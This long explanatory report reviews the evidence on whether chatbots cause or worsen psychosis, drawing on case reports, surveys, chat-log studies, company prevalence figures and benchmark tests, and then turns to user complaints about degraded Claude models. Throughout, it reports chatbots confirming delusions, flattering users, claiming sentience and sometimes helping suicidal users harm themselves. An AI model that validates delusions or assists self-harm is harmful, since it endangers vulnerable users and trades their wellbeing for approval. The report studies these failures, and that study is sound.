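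Many families allege that a chatbot made an existing illness worse, but neither the WHO system nor the Naranjo scale has a separate grade for this. Doctors can still express that judgement in words. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* describes a patient whose doctors thought the chatbot was one of several factors that affected his behaviour, engagement with treatment and mental state, but not the primary cause.

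In another case, a blood test helped identify the cause. PsyPost's *His psychosis was a mystery until doctors learned about ChatGPT's health advice* describes a man who bought sodium bromide online after what he took to be ChatGPT's endorsement. His blood contained 1,700 milligrams of bromide per litre, while the upper limit of the normal range is 7.3. His symptoms subsided after he stopped taking it and received treatment. Bromide is a convincing cause of his psychosis, but his doctors did not have his chat logs, so they could not confirm what ChatGPT had told him. Ms A's doctors, by contrast, knew what the chatbot wrote but had no test for what made her ill.

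### Reports from people who blame a chatbot

Collecting many cases can show which beliefs and events recur, but it does not remove the confounding in each case, and the results depend heavily on how the cases were found.

The Human Line Project is a support group, so the people who contact it usually already think a chatbot has harmed them or someone close to them. Morrin and colleagues took their 185 reports from 237 responses to a form on its website, after removing duplicates and responses with too little detail. Clinically experienced raters judged that 102 of the reports (55.1 per cent) described delusions. According to 50 of those 102 reports, the chatbot had validated the person's beliefs.

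Ninety-five people reported on themselves, and 90 relatives, partners or others reported on someone else. The two groups filled in different forms, and their answers differ greatly.

| Share of reports mentioning | Reporting on themselves | Reporting on someone else |
|---|---|---|
| Previous psychiatric diagnosis | 54.7% | 8.9% |
| Delusions | 48.4% | 62.2% |
| Belief that the AI was conscious | 16.8% | 45.6% |
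| Isolation | 30.5% | 84.4% |
| Chatbot validated beliefs | 37.9% | 25.6% |

In the paper, more than half of the people who reported on themselves had an earlier diagnosis of mental illness. The overall figure is 32.4 per cent, but it includes cases reported by relatives, whose form did not ask about earlier diagnoses, so it does not show that the other two-thirds had been well.

The form for relatives included questions about whether the person had become isolated and had said the AI was conscious, which probably explains some of the high figures in those rows. It had no question about what the chatbot had replied, so the finding that chatbots validated about half of the delusions is a count of the accounts that happened to mention it. The true share could be much higher.

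The questions are also worded as if the chatbot's role were already established. One is about how the person's behaviour or emotions changed "after connecting with the AI", and another is about "the type of harm caused". The relatives' form has no questions about sleep, medication or drug use, which make Ms A's case hard to interpret. A better form would include those questions before any mention of a chatbot.

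Morrin and colleagues count 83 reports (44.9 per cent) as a suspected first episode of mental illness. This figure is the most relevant to whether chatbots make healthy people ill, but it is also among the least reliable. The raters' agreement on it was 0.35, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It is hard to tell when an illness began from brief accounts written months later, often by someone other than the person affected.

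Some people are also unlikely to appear in the collection. A person who still believes a chatbot is conscious has no reason to report that belief as a harm, so first-hand reports probably come mostly from people who have recovered at least some insight. People who became delusional while using a chatbot but whose families blame something else will be missing too.

Cases in the press are selected differently. Managed Healthcare Executive (2025) describes an earlier study in which Morrin and others examined 17 cases from news articles published between April and June 2025. Some people believed they were having a spiritual awakening or had a mission, some believed the AI was sentient or godlike, and some fell in love with it. The same themes appear among the 185 reports, but this is weaker confirmation than it seems, because journalists and the Human Line Project may have heard from the same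 people, and publicity may have prompted some of the reports.

### Records from a psychiatric service

The Aarhus researchers searched more than ten million notes on nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and common misspellings, according to Petrova (2026), in *AI and mental health*. This method didn't rely on anyone blaming a chatbot. The search found 181 notes about 126 patients. Two researchers read the notes and agreed that chatbots might have harmed 38 of the patients. Of those 38, eleven had delusions, six had suicidal thoughts or had sought ways to injure themselves, and five had eating disorders that they reinforced by using a chatbot to count calories.

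The same notes described 32 patients who used chatbots in ways that seemed constructive, such as understanding their symptoms or having company, and 20 who used them for practical tasks. The Human Line Project would hear about few of these people. Even so, the 38 harmful cases and 52 apparently harmless ones in the notes don't measure how risky chatbots are, because a psychiatrist is more likely to write down a patient's strange conversation with ChatGPT than a routine one, such as a request for a recipe.

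Thirty-eight in 54,000 is about seven patients in 10,000, but this is not the rate of harm either, because staff did not routinely ask about chatbots and nobody knows how many of the patients used one. Østergaard, who led the research, thinks that the 38 are "the tip of the iceberg". He may well be right about the number of patients with such problems. But the researchers' criteria also covered patients whose delusions were about a chatbot, and some of them might have been just as ill with a delusion about something else.

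Everyone in the study was already a psychiatric patient, so it is better evidence about aggravated illness than about new illness in healthy people. NR Times' *AI chatbots may worsen mental illness, study warns* (2026) quotes Østergaard as saying that chatbots are risky for people with severe conditions such as schizophrenia or bipolar disorder. His advice is a sensible precaution, because asking a patient about chatbot use takes a psychiatrist very little effort.

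### What chat logs add

A person recovering from psychosis may not remember whether they or the chatbot first suggested that the chatbot was conscious, and their family may never have known. A chat log can settle this because it records the order of events and the chatbot's replies. Its timestamps also give a rough record of lost sleep by showing when the person was awake and typing.

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026), led from Stanford University, is the largest study of such logs and covers 391,562 messages from 19 people. Some volunteered through a survey for people harmed by chatbots, and others came through the Human Line Project or journalists who had investigated their stories. These 19 people may overlap with the 185 reports, so adding the two totals could count some people twice. The researchers also excluded logs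 that showed no sign of delusions, which is why all 19 people's logs show them.

An AI model labelled the messages because there were too many for people to read closely. In a sample the researchers checked, the labels matched the majority of human judges 78 per cent of the time. Some labels were much less reliable. The researchers confirmed 82 of 133 user messages that the model had marked as expressing violent thoughts.

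By these labels, 15.5 per cent of the users' messages showed delusional thinking. The chatbots presented themselves as sentient in 21.2 per cent of their messages, and in 37.5 per cent they ascribed great significance to the user or the user's ideas. Users expressed suicidal thoughts or thoughts of self-harm in 69 messages. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56 per cent of these cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in about 10 per cent. (For violent thoughts, the paper gives two conflicting figures for how often the chatbot encouraged the user, 17 per cent and a third.)

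Some of these reports are damning regardless of what caused the users' illnesses. A chatbot that helps a suicidal person harm themselves has failed, even if it played no part in causing psychosis.

The case for flattery as a cause of delusions is weaker, because the study has no comparison group. The same chatbots may have flattered thousands of healthy people just as extravagantly. Moore and colleagues also found that conversations continued for more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest. Such messages might keep people talking, or people who are already attached to a chatbot might both say so and stay longer. Logs from equally heavy users who remained well would help answer both questions.

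### Who leads whom?

*The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) used logs from the same 19 people to examine whether the user or the chatbot was driving the delusions. An AI model marked whether each message endorsed a delusion. The researchers then used a statistical model to predict each mark from the earlier ones, accounting for the user's and chatbot's influence on each other and on their own later messages. The statistical model fitted the data much worse when they removed the chatbot's influence on the user.

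The users had a strong immediate effect on the chatbots, but it faded almost at once. The chatbots' effect on the users was weaker and lasted nearly twice as long. The chatbots' effect on themselves was the largest overall. On average, their earlier messages roughly tripled the odds that their next one would endorse a delusion. The chatbots' messages raised the odds that the users' next messages would endorse one by nearly half.

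Amandeep Jutla, who has tested how chatbots respond to psychotic prompts, told Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma* that talking to one is "essentially chatting with yourself". Mehta and colleagues' results suggest this is only partly true, because a chatbot that has endorsed a delusion tends to keep doing so even if the user has moved on for a few messages.

Their method tests whether one thing helps predict another, which is weaker than showing that one causes the other. Suppose a man is becoming manic overnight. At one o'clock his message contains hints of grandiosity that a yes-or-no label misses, and the chatbot's reply echoes them. Ten minutes later he writes something openly delusional. The chatbot's reply would have helped predict that message even if he would have written it anyway.

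This is a realistic worry, because about a third of the user messages that the AI model marked as delusional did not look delusional to most human judges. Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that hidden factors could bias their model's results and that it treats the labels as error-free. Their study is modest evidence that the influence runs in both directions. It is better evidence that chatbots fail to recover after endorsing a delusion, since that concerns only the chatbots' behaviour, which developers can test directly.

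### What the logs leave out

Encouragement in a chat log may do little to show whether the chatbot made the user ill. If ChatGPT would have encouraged almost anyone who wrote what Ms A wrote, her log would contain encouragement whether or not ChatGPT made her ill, and the likelihood ratio would be close to 1. A log would be stronger evidence if it showed a user doubting an idea, giving in after repeated assurances and then acting on it, or if it showed the chatbot introducing a belief the user had never mentioned.

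Ms A's log partly shows what she and ChatGPT each contributed. She introduced the idea that her brother had left something for her to find, and she pressed ChatGPT for it. ChatGPT added the claim about resurrection tools and assured her that she was not crazy. This is much stronger evidence that ChatGPT amplified her delusion than that it started it.

Paul Appelbaum, a psychiatrist at Columbia University who was not involved in her care, told Live Science that psychiatrists should rely on careful timelines and history-taking in such cases instead of assumptions about the cause. A chat log is only part of such a timeline because it doesn't record medication or what the person was saying to friends. Moore and colleagues also note that the logs they received often did not cover a user's whole history with chatbots.

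Psychiatrists at the University of California, San Francisco, and researchers at Stanford are planning a study that should fill some of these gaps. According to López González, they intend to compare patients' chat logs with their mental-health histories and treatment records. They could then see, for example, whether a patient's messages changed before or after a new prescription.

An experiment could show what would have happened without the chatbot, but Mehta and colleagues point out that it would be unethical to provoke delusions like these in volunteers. Logs from people who became ill, however many there are, cannot show how common such illness is or how many others had the same kind of conversation without becoming ill.

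## Do chatbot harms show up in trials and whole populations?

To find out how often chatbots make people ill, researchers can look for a rise in illness across a population, compare heavy users with light ones, or randomly assign people to use a chatbot or not. All three methods could miss an effect that harmed thousands of people a year, because psychosis is rare and chatbot use is very common.

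### How many people would become ill anyway?

In pooled studies from many countries, about 27 in every 100,000 adults developed a psychotic disorder each year. At that rate, a billion chatbot users would have about 270,000 new cases a year, or roughly 5,000 a week, even if chatbots were harmless.

Many of those people would have asked a chatbot for mental-health advice before they became ill. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health*, a survey of young Americans, found that 19.2 per cent had done so. If young people who develop psychosis were no different from the rest, about 190 in every 1,000 would have asked a chatbot by coincidence. The real share is probably higher, because people who feel unwell have more reason to ask. Among respondents who had talked to a doctor about their mental health in the past six months, 27.7 per cent had asked a chatbot for such advice.

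Nearly two-thirds of those who had asked a chatbot for advice had told nobody, so families and doctors will also miss some cases in which a chatbot did play a part.

If chatbots caused one extra case of psychosis a year for every 100,000 users, there would be 10,000 extra cases a year among a billion users. But the overall rate would rise only from 27 to 28 per 100,000, or by about 4 per cent.

A national health register could easily miss an increase this small. In a country of 10 million adults, doctors would normally diagnose about 2,700 new cases a year. Chance alone would often move the total by 50 and occasionally by 100. The chatbots would add 100 cases if every adult used one, and fewer otherwise.

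In a country ten times larger, the 1,000 extra cases would be distinguishable from chance, but not from the effects of other changes. A change in cannabis use, access to psychiatrists or record-keeping might also alter the rate by 4 per cent. Studies based on population registers report about two and a half times as much schizophrenia as studies that count people when they first contact a service.

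The harm would be even harder to see if it fell on a few heavy users. Suppose that 1 per cent of adults talk to chatbots for hours a day and that this doubles their risk. The country of 10 million would have 27 more cases a year, an increase of 1 per cent. A flat national trend would therefore provide almost no evidence about whether chatbots harm heavy users.

A flat trend could still rule out a large effect on everyone. If chatbots doubled the risk for all their users and most adults used them, psychiatric services would notice far more new patients.

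### What the companies have counted

AI companies can examine far more conversations than outside researchers can. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives the best-known figures. The company worked with clinicians to define signs of trouble, then estimated that in a given week about 0.07 per cent of active users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15 per cent showed explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15 per cent seemed unusually attached to ChatGPT. Some users belong to more than one group.

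ChatGPT had roughly 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.07 per cent is about 560,000 people. That is more than twice the number of new psychotic disorders normally expected among 800 million people in a year. But OpenAI counted people who were already ill as well as people who had just become ill, so the comparison does not show that ChatGPT was causing an epidemic. As a rough guide, one person in 250 has a psychotic illness at any given time, which would be over three million ChatGPT users. Most of them evidently did not show signs that OpenAI's system recognised in a given week.

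In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, examined 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. They looked for "disempowerment", their term for a conversation leaving someone with false beliefs, with value judgements that are not really their own, or acting against their own values. One AI model discarded clearly irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one graded disempowerment in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe.

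For beliefs, a severe grade means Claude confirmed a delusion or supplied fabricated information. This happened in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The researchers call it "potential" distortion because the user might not have believed what Claude wrote. They also looked for signs that users had adopted a distorted belief, such as acting on it, and found them in 0.048 per cent of conversations.

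| What the company counted | Out of | Share |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: possible signs of psychosis or mania | Users active in a week | 0.07% |
| OpenAI: explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | Users active in a week | 0.15% |
| Anthropic: severe potential to distort beliefs | Conversations | 0.076% |
| Anthropic: signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief | Conversations | 0.048% |

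The first and third figures are not comparable, though they look alike, because one is a share of people and the other is a share of conversations, and a single user may have dozens of conversations in a week. Also, about 40 per cent of the Claude conversations were about software development, where the researchers found few problems.

In *New Study Examines How Often AI Psychosis Actually Happens*, Tangermann wrote on the news site Futurism that one in 1,300 conversations "led to reality distortion", but that figure is for potential distortion. Tangermann notes near the end that the research did not confirm harm, yet the headline implies that the study measured a rate of psychosis, which it did not. Even the lower figure isn't a rate of psychosis, since it includes people who took up a conspiracy theory and acted on it without necessarily being ill.

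### How a detector's mistakes distort a rare event

OpenAI warns in a footnote that if a disease affects one person in 10,000, even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. The same problem affects its own estimate. If a company simply reports the share of users its system flags, the true share is

(share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

The detection rate is the share of affected users that the system catches, and the false-alarm rate is the share of unaffected users that it flags by mistake. Suppose OpenAI's system catches 80 per cent of affected users and wrongly flags only five in every 10,000 of the others. The true share of users with signs of psychosis or mania would then be

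(0.0007 − 0.0005) / (0.8 − 0.0005) ≈ 0.00025

or 0.025 per cent. That is about a third of the published figure, and most of the flagged users would be false alarms. But if the system never raises a false alarm and catches only half the affected users, the true share is 0.14 per cent, twice the published figure. OpenAI did not give either error rate with its estimate, so it could be wrong by this much in either direction.

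Sharma and colleagues checked their system against human judgements, and over 95 per cent of its grades were within one level of the human grade. This is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because a system that graded every moderate conversation as severe could still pass. The 0.076 per cent graded as severe is about 1,140 conversations. If the system had wrongly graded one in 2,500 of the others as severe, about 600 of the 1,140 would be mistakes.

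The published margin of error for adopted beliefs, 0.045 to 0.052 per cent, accounts only for chance in which conversations were sampled. The estimate may also be too low, because the first AI model discarded about a tenth of the relevant conversations and people who act on a false belief may never return to tell Claude.

Consistent errors would matter less if the companies published the same measurement repeatedly, because a real change could still show up. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) gives no new figures on how many users show these signs. The company had already cautioned that later estimates might not be comparable, because it keeps changing its definitions and methods.

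Sharma and colleagues found that moderate and severe problems became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, particularly after May, among conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. New Claude models and the first prominent stories about chatbot delusions both came out that month, and the kind of person who rates conversations may also have changed. The researchers say they don't know the cause. They also found that users rated these conversations more favorably than average, so training a chatbot to win approval might make the problem worse.

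### A survey of friends and relatives

In 2025 Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, tried to estimate the rate of AI psychosis without company data. For Astral Codex Ten's *In Search Of AI Psychosis*, he asked his readers whether they, a relative, a co-worker or one of their 100 closest friends had shown signs of it. He did not reveal the subject in advance, so people who knew of a case had no special reason to take part. The 4,156 respondents reported 77 cases.

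Alexander assumed that each person was answering for about 150 people, which gives

77 / (4,156 × 150) ≈ 1 in 8,100

He rounded this to one in 10,000 a year. Readers described 60 cases clearly enough for him to classify them as at least loosely psychotic. In 19, the person had a psychotic illness before using the chatbot, and in another 19 they had an obvious risk factor such as drug use. Sixteen people had only acquired odd ideas. The remaining six had become clearly psychotic with no known history or risk factor. They made up a tenth of the cases, so Alexander's strict estimate is one in 100,000 a year.

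The assumption of 150 people matters because 50 would triple the rate. Alexander tested it by asking how many of the same people were identical twins or named Michael, and his method came close to the known figures (0.3 per cent against 0.4 for twins, and 1.2 against 1.3 for Michaels). The check works better for names than for delusions, because people know their friends' names but a friend may hide an illness, which would make the estimate too low. The estimate could also be too high, because someone with a dramatic story about an acquaintance might be tempted to count that person among their 100 closest friends.

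The strict estimate is much less certain than the loose one. It rests on only six cases, so allowing for chance alone, the true rate could be anywhere from about a third of the estimate to just over twice the estimate. Also, "no risk factor" means only that the respondent didn't mention one.

The survey also doesn't show that chatbots caused the six cases. Among the 623,400 people it supposedly covered, about 170 would normally develop a psychotic disorder each year. If one in 20 of those patients were using a chatbot heavily, there would be about eight cases by coincidence, though some of those patients would have had earlier warning signs. Alexander offers his figures only as order-of-magnitude estimates, which is about as much precision as the survey can support. His strict rate is one case per 100,000 people, and a national register could miss an increase of that size.

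A search of medical records gives a lower figure. Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026) reports that doctors at Vanderbilt University Medical Center identified 28 cases among 215,712 mental-health patients over more than three years. These patients should be at higher risk than the friends of a blog's readers, so either Alexander's loose estimate is too high or the records missed many cases.

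### Heavy users were different to begin with

Heavy and light users are hard to compare fairly because the heavy users may already be more vulnerable. Buck and Maheux (2026), in *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences*, surveyed Americans aged 18 to 25 in July 2025 and found that this is probably true.

Respondents completed a standard questionnaire about unusual experiences and how distressing they are. Of the 846 who had used generative AI, 241 scored above the cut-off for raised risk of psychosis. This is a screening result, not a diagnosis, and most people who score that high will never develop a psychotic disorder.

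| | Lower risk | Raised risk |
|---|---|---|
| Use AI chatbots several times a day | 9.9% | 22.0% |
| Start six or more conversations on a day of use | 9.5% | 18.0% |
| Usually spend over 30 minutes per session | 10.4% | 13.3% |

Chance could explain the difference in the last row but not in the other two. People at raised risk were also more likely to regard a chatbot as a friend, therapist or romantic partner. Between 13 and 31 per cent of them, depending on the question, reported interactions related to delusions, such as using a chatbot to reinforce a suspicion.

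Buck and Maheux asked all their questions at one time, so their survey can't separate an effect of heavy use from reverse causation or from confounders such as loneliness and poor sleep. Part of the link with delusion-related interactions arises because both questionnaires ask about strange beliefs.

The survey is more useful as a warning about other studies. Among people who used chatbots several times a day, 47 per cent were at raised risk, compared with 26 per cent of less frequent users. Suppose that people at raised risk develop psychosis ten times as often as others, and that chatbots have no effect on anyone. The frequent users would still have about 1.6 times as much psychosis as the rest:

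(0.47 × 10 + 0.53) / (0.26 × 10 + 0.74) ≈ 1.6

A newspaper could report that heavy chatbot use "raises the risk of psychosis by 60 per cent" even if the entire difference in risk between heavy users and other people existed before any of them started using chatbots.

### Imitating a trial with survey data

Target trial emulation can make such comparisons fairer. Researchers first write down the randomised trial they would run if they could, including who could enter, what each group would do, when follow-up would begin and what they would measure. They then find people in existing data who fit that plan. To imitate random assignment, they give some people more weight than others until the groups look alike at the start. If frequent AI users tend to be younger, for example, each young person in the other group counts for more.

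Perlis, Gunning and colleagues (2026), in *Emulated trial of artificial intelligence use and subsequent depressive outcomes*, applied this to a US survey that ran in three waves between June 2024 and January 2025. At the start, 19,099 adults said how often they used generative AI, and 15 per cent used it several times a week or more. The researchers compared later changes in depression between these frequent users and the other respondents, using a nine-question scale that runs from 0 to 27.

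Frequent users ended up 0.18 points less depressed than the others, with a margin of error from 0.94 points less to 0.59 points more. So AI use is unlikely to have made the average frequent user even one point worse on this scale. A computer search for groups that reacted differently found no significant differences.

This is useful evidence against the idea that ordinary AI use makes people depressed, but only 3,109 people, or 16.3 per cent, returned for the follow-up. If both groups returned at the same rate, about 470 of them were frequent users. Someone who had become badly depressed might well ignore a survey, and if this happened more often among frequent users, the study would underestimate the harm.

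Weighting can balance only what a survey has measured. If frequent users had better jobs or more supportive friends that the survey didn't record, these advantages could hide a harmful effect. The frequent users had also started using AI before the study began. Anyone AI had already made depressed would enter the study with a high depression score, and anyone who had felt worse and stopped using it would count as an infrequent user. A real trial would avoid this problem by starting with people who had not yet used the product.

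The study also combined use for work, school and personal reasons, so someone who used AI to write spreadsheets three times a week counted the same as someone who talked to a chatbot all night. If depression scores rose by 10 points in 1 per cent of frequent users, the group's average would rise by only 0.1 points, well within the margin of error. Perlis and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out harm to vulnerable people. Their data also end before the April 2025 update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o more flattering, and they did not study psychosis.

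### What a randomised trial could detect

Random assignment solves the problem of vulnerable people choosing to use chatbots more, but only if researchers control the thing they want to test. *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2026) cites two studies from OpenAI and MIT that linked heavy chatbot use with more loneliness, isolation and emotional dependence. The most isolated participants accounted for these results.

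If participants choose how much to chat, a link between the amount of use and harm has the same weakness as Buck and Maheux's survey. Researchers who randomly give people either a warm chatbot or a formal one can fairly compare the two chatbots. But if people who chat for an hour a day end up lonelier than people who chat for five minutes, the lonelier people may have wanted to chat more. To test the effect of the amount of use, researchers would have to assign that at random too, for example by asking half of a group of heavy users to cut down.

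A trial with about 400 people in each group would have a good chance of detecting a small difference in loneliness (a fifth of a standard deviation). Psychosis is far too rare for a trial of that size to detect a difference in it. If 1,000 people took part for a month, researchers would expect about one new case of psychotic disorder in every 44 such trials.

Researchers would need about 87,000 people in each group for a year to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the risk of psychosis, from 27 to 54 cases per 100,000 people a year. They would need more than 40 million in each group to detect one extra case per 100,000. A chatbot trial in which nobody develops psychosis is therefore no evidence that chatbots don't cause it.

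Trials can still test the steps that might lead to psychosis, by measuring whether a flattering chatbot makes people sleep less, see friends less or become surer of a doubtful idea. The case for direct harm would be weaker if even heavy users showed none of these changes. If they showed all of them, researchers would still need to find out whether the changes ever lead to illness.

### What chatbots write in tests

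Testing a chatbot is much easier than testing its effect on people. For *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) took 589 passages from the chat logs of 18 of the 19 users the Stanford-led team had already studied. They had a range of models write the next reply to each passage, then used another AI model to judge whether the reply showed any of 16 worrying or protective behaviours.

The table gives results for some of the models. The first column covers behaviours such as endorsing a delusion, and the second covers replies that helped a user towards self-harm or violence.

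| Model | Delusional behaviours | Helped with harm |
|---|---|---|
| Original replies in the users' chats | 86.2% | 11.7% |
| GPT-4o, tested again | 50.3% | 6.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.1% | 8.9% |
| Grok 4.20, without reasoning | 70.0% | 11.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.6% | Under 1% |

Every model did better than the original replies, partly because the researchers chose passages where the original chatbot had behaved badly. A second attempt was likely to look better even from the same model. The rate was 86 per cent for the original replies, most of which GPT-4o wrote, and 50 per cent when GPT-4o tried again. Comparing GPT-4o's second attempt with GPT-5.4 is fairer, and the fall from 50 to 16 per cent is still large. Differences of a few percentage points mean little, because the AI judge has the same limited accuracy as the labels in the earlier study.

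Progress was uneven across companies and versions. GPT-4o was worse on delusions than the older GPT-4 Turbo, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was worse than the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

Conversation length also mattered. When the researchers added 350 earlier messages from the same chat, the rate of failing to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0 to 41.1 per cent. A company that tests its chatbot only with short conversations could therefore overestimate its safety. Nicholls and colleagues had already examined the effect of conversation history in five models. According to Moore and colleagues, that study used a single simulated conversation to produce 200 test items and judged the results by hand. Using real conversations from 18 people is a clear improvement, but the sample is still small.

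*How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) describes a test in which 15 models received the same script of a user gradually becoming psychotic over 30 days. The models' behaviour followed four paths. A fixed script makes models easy to compare. It can also reveal a failure that no single reply would show, because each reply may look harmless while the whole conversation points to a serious illness.

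*Lost in Delusion* (2026) compared matched conversations in which simulated users were equally distressed but only some were delusional. The models recognised the distress about equally well in both cases but differed in whether they acted on it. Replies were risky mainly when they combined sympathy with acceptance of the delusion. A hypothetical example is a reply that comforts a frightened man and agrees that his neighbours are spying on him. Explicit instructions to look for delusions improved the replies, which suggests that developers could fix part of the problem.

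OpenAI reports large improvements in its own tests. In an automated evaluation of more than 1,000 difficult mental-health conversations, 92 per cent of replies from the updated GPT-5 met the company's standards, compared with 27 per cent from the previous version. Clinicians who compared the new model with GPT-4o found 39 per cent fewer unsatisfactory replies. The clinicians agreed with one another only 71 to 77 per cent of the time, so there is some doubt about what counts as a good reply.

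Better test results may not carry over to ordinary use. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) examined real health conversations from four countries in the Global South. In all four, the share of conversations that an AI judge rated as high-risk rose with each newer model, from GPT-3.5 through GPT-4o and GPT-5 to GPT-5.1. People may have begun asking the newer models about more serious problems, so the rise doesn't prove that these models give worse advice. It is still a good reason to check real conversations as well as test scores.

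None of these tests can show what happens to a user. In DelusionEval, the user's messages were replies to the original chatbot, and they stay the same whatever the new model writes. If GPT-5.4 tells a man that he has not discovered a secret code, his next message in the test still reads as if the chatbot had agreed with him. In real life he might have calmed down, argued until the chatbot gave in, or switched to another one. Dohnány and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini play both the user and the chatbot, so each side could respond to the other. Paranoia on each side increased paranoia on the other, but a model imitating a paranoid person may not change its mind as a person would.

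The fall in delusional behaviours from 50 to 16 per cent therefore does not mean that a new model will cause two-thirds fewer delusions. It might prevent none if the users would have become ill anyway, or nearly all if one firm contradiction early on is enough to stop a delusion from growing.

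## Have complaints about AI systems that looked imaginary turned out to be right?

Complaints about AI systems that looked imaginary have turned out to be right several times. The clearest cases are complaints that a model has "got worse". These concern bad code and odd answers rather than illness, but they raise the same question of whether people are noticing a real change or only expecting one. They are easier to settle because the company that runs the model has records of what it changed and when.

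There are good reasons to doubt complaints that an AI system has got worse. Suppose a programming tool fails at one task in ten, and each user gives it 20 tasks a day. The average user sees two failures a day, but about 4 per cent of users will see five or more by chance. With a million users, that is over 40,000 people a day who could think the tool has got worse when it hasn't changed.

A model's performance can also vary without an update. In *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, Tschisgale and Wulff (2026) gave one fixed version of GPT-4o the same physics problem ten times every three hours for about three months. Its average score showed no overall decline, but it rose and fell in daily and weekly patterns by up to 14 points out of 100. The study used only one problem, so other researchers should check the result with more problems.

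In July 2023, many users thought GPT-4 was deteriorating, and similar complaints about other AI systems later turned out to have real causes. At the time, the programmer Simon Willison made a reasonable guess, in *Study claims ChatGPT is losing capability, but some experts aren't convinced* (2023), that the novelty had worn off and people were noticing more of GPT-4's flaws.

### Three faults at once

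In August and early September 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models complained of worse answers. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) traces the problem to three faults in the systems that ran the models:

- From 5 August, a routing error sent some requests for the Claude Sonnet 4 model to servers meant for a version that could handle much longer inputs.
- From 25 August, a wrong setting sometimes gave a high probability to words that should almost never appear. Users saw Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, and obvious errors in code.
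- In late August, a change to the software that picks each next word exposed a hidden fault, which sometimes removed the most probable word from consideration.

The routing error at first affected about 0.8 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers made the error much more common. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16 per cent of requests, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025).

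About 30 per cent of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong server, and their next messages were then likely to go there too. On Google's cloud service, the error affected fewer than one request in 250,000. One programmer could therefore get a run of bad answers while a colleague using the same model through Google saw nothing wrong, and both of their accounts would be accurate.

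Anthropic admitted that its tests "simply didn't capture the degradation users were reporting", in a passage Willison quotes in *Anthropic*. One reason it gave was that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Another may have been that sending some requests to the wrong server changed the test scores too little to notice. Suppose a model normally gets 90 per cent of 1,000 test questions right, but only 60 per cent of those sent to the wrong server. If 0.8 per cent are sent there, the score falls by about a quarter of a point, while chance alone typically moves it by about one point. At 16 per cent the score would fall by nearly five points, but only if the test questions took the same route as users' requests. Anthropic has since promised to run quality tests continuously on the systems its customers use.

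Privacy rules also limited which conversations the engineers could read, so they depended on users to send them examples. In its public log of the incident, *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic thanks users for "detailed community reports" that helped it find the faults.

Negative reports jumped on 29 August, which is the best evidence that users were noticing something real. Users had no way of knowing about that day's traffic change, and Anthropic's own staff did not immediately connect it with the complaints, so this was close to an accidental blinded experiment. Earlier complaints may have made people more alert, but that wouldn't explain why the jump came on the day the fault became more common.

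Anthropic says it never reduces quality because of demand or the time of day. If that is true, users who suspected the company of quietly saving money had correctly noticed that the answers were worse but misidentified the cause.

### Claude Code in 2026

Complaints about Claude Code grew again in March and April 2026. Fortune (2026) reports that an AI executive at the chip company AMD called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks", and that some users felt "gaslit" by Anthropic's response. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* then described three changes that had made Claude Code worse.

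| Change | Dates active | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code did less reasoning by default | 4 March to 7 April | Faster answers that seemed less intelligent |
| A fault kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning after a user took a break of over an hour | 26 March to 10 April | Forgetfulness and repetition |
| A new instruction imposed strict word limits | 16 to 20 April | Worse code |

Users described very different problems depending on when they used Claude Code and which features they relied on, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026). They were running into different faults, but an investigator might have taken the inconsistency as a sign that they were imagining the problems.

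Anthropic began investigating in early March but at first could not distinguish the complaints from the usual variation in feedback. Many of its staff were not using the customers' version, and an unrelated change to the display hid the deletion fault in most sessions. The word limits had passed several weeks of testing. Engineers found the damage only when they removed the instructions line by line and ran a wider set of tests, one of which showed a 3 per cent drop. The company credited the discovery of the problems to users who had sent feedback or posted specific examples that others could reproduce.

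Anthropic deliberately reduced the reasoning. It had found in tests that this would make the tool slightly less intelligent but much faster, and it told users about the change in a message in Claude Code. Some users may therefore have expected worse answers, but they were also right that the tool had traded some intelligence for speed. Anthropic says it never intentionally degrades its models. That claim is defensible because the models themselves had not changed, but the distinction doesn't help users whose code got worse.

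Willison (2026) concluded in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* that the complaints were "grounded in real problems", but some of them could still have been wrong. None of the three changes was in force from 11 to 15 April, although people who hadn't updated to the latest version could still have had the deletion fault. If someone with an up-to-date version first noticed a decline on 13 April, Anthropic's account doesn't explain it.

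### A fault that the investigation missed

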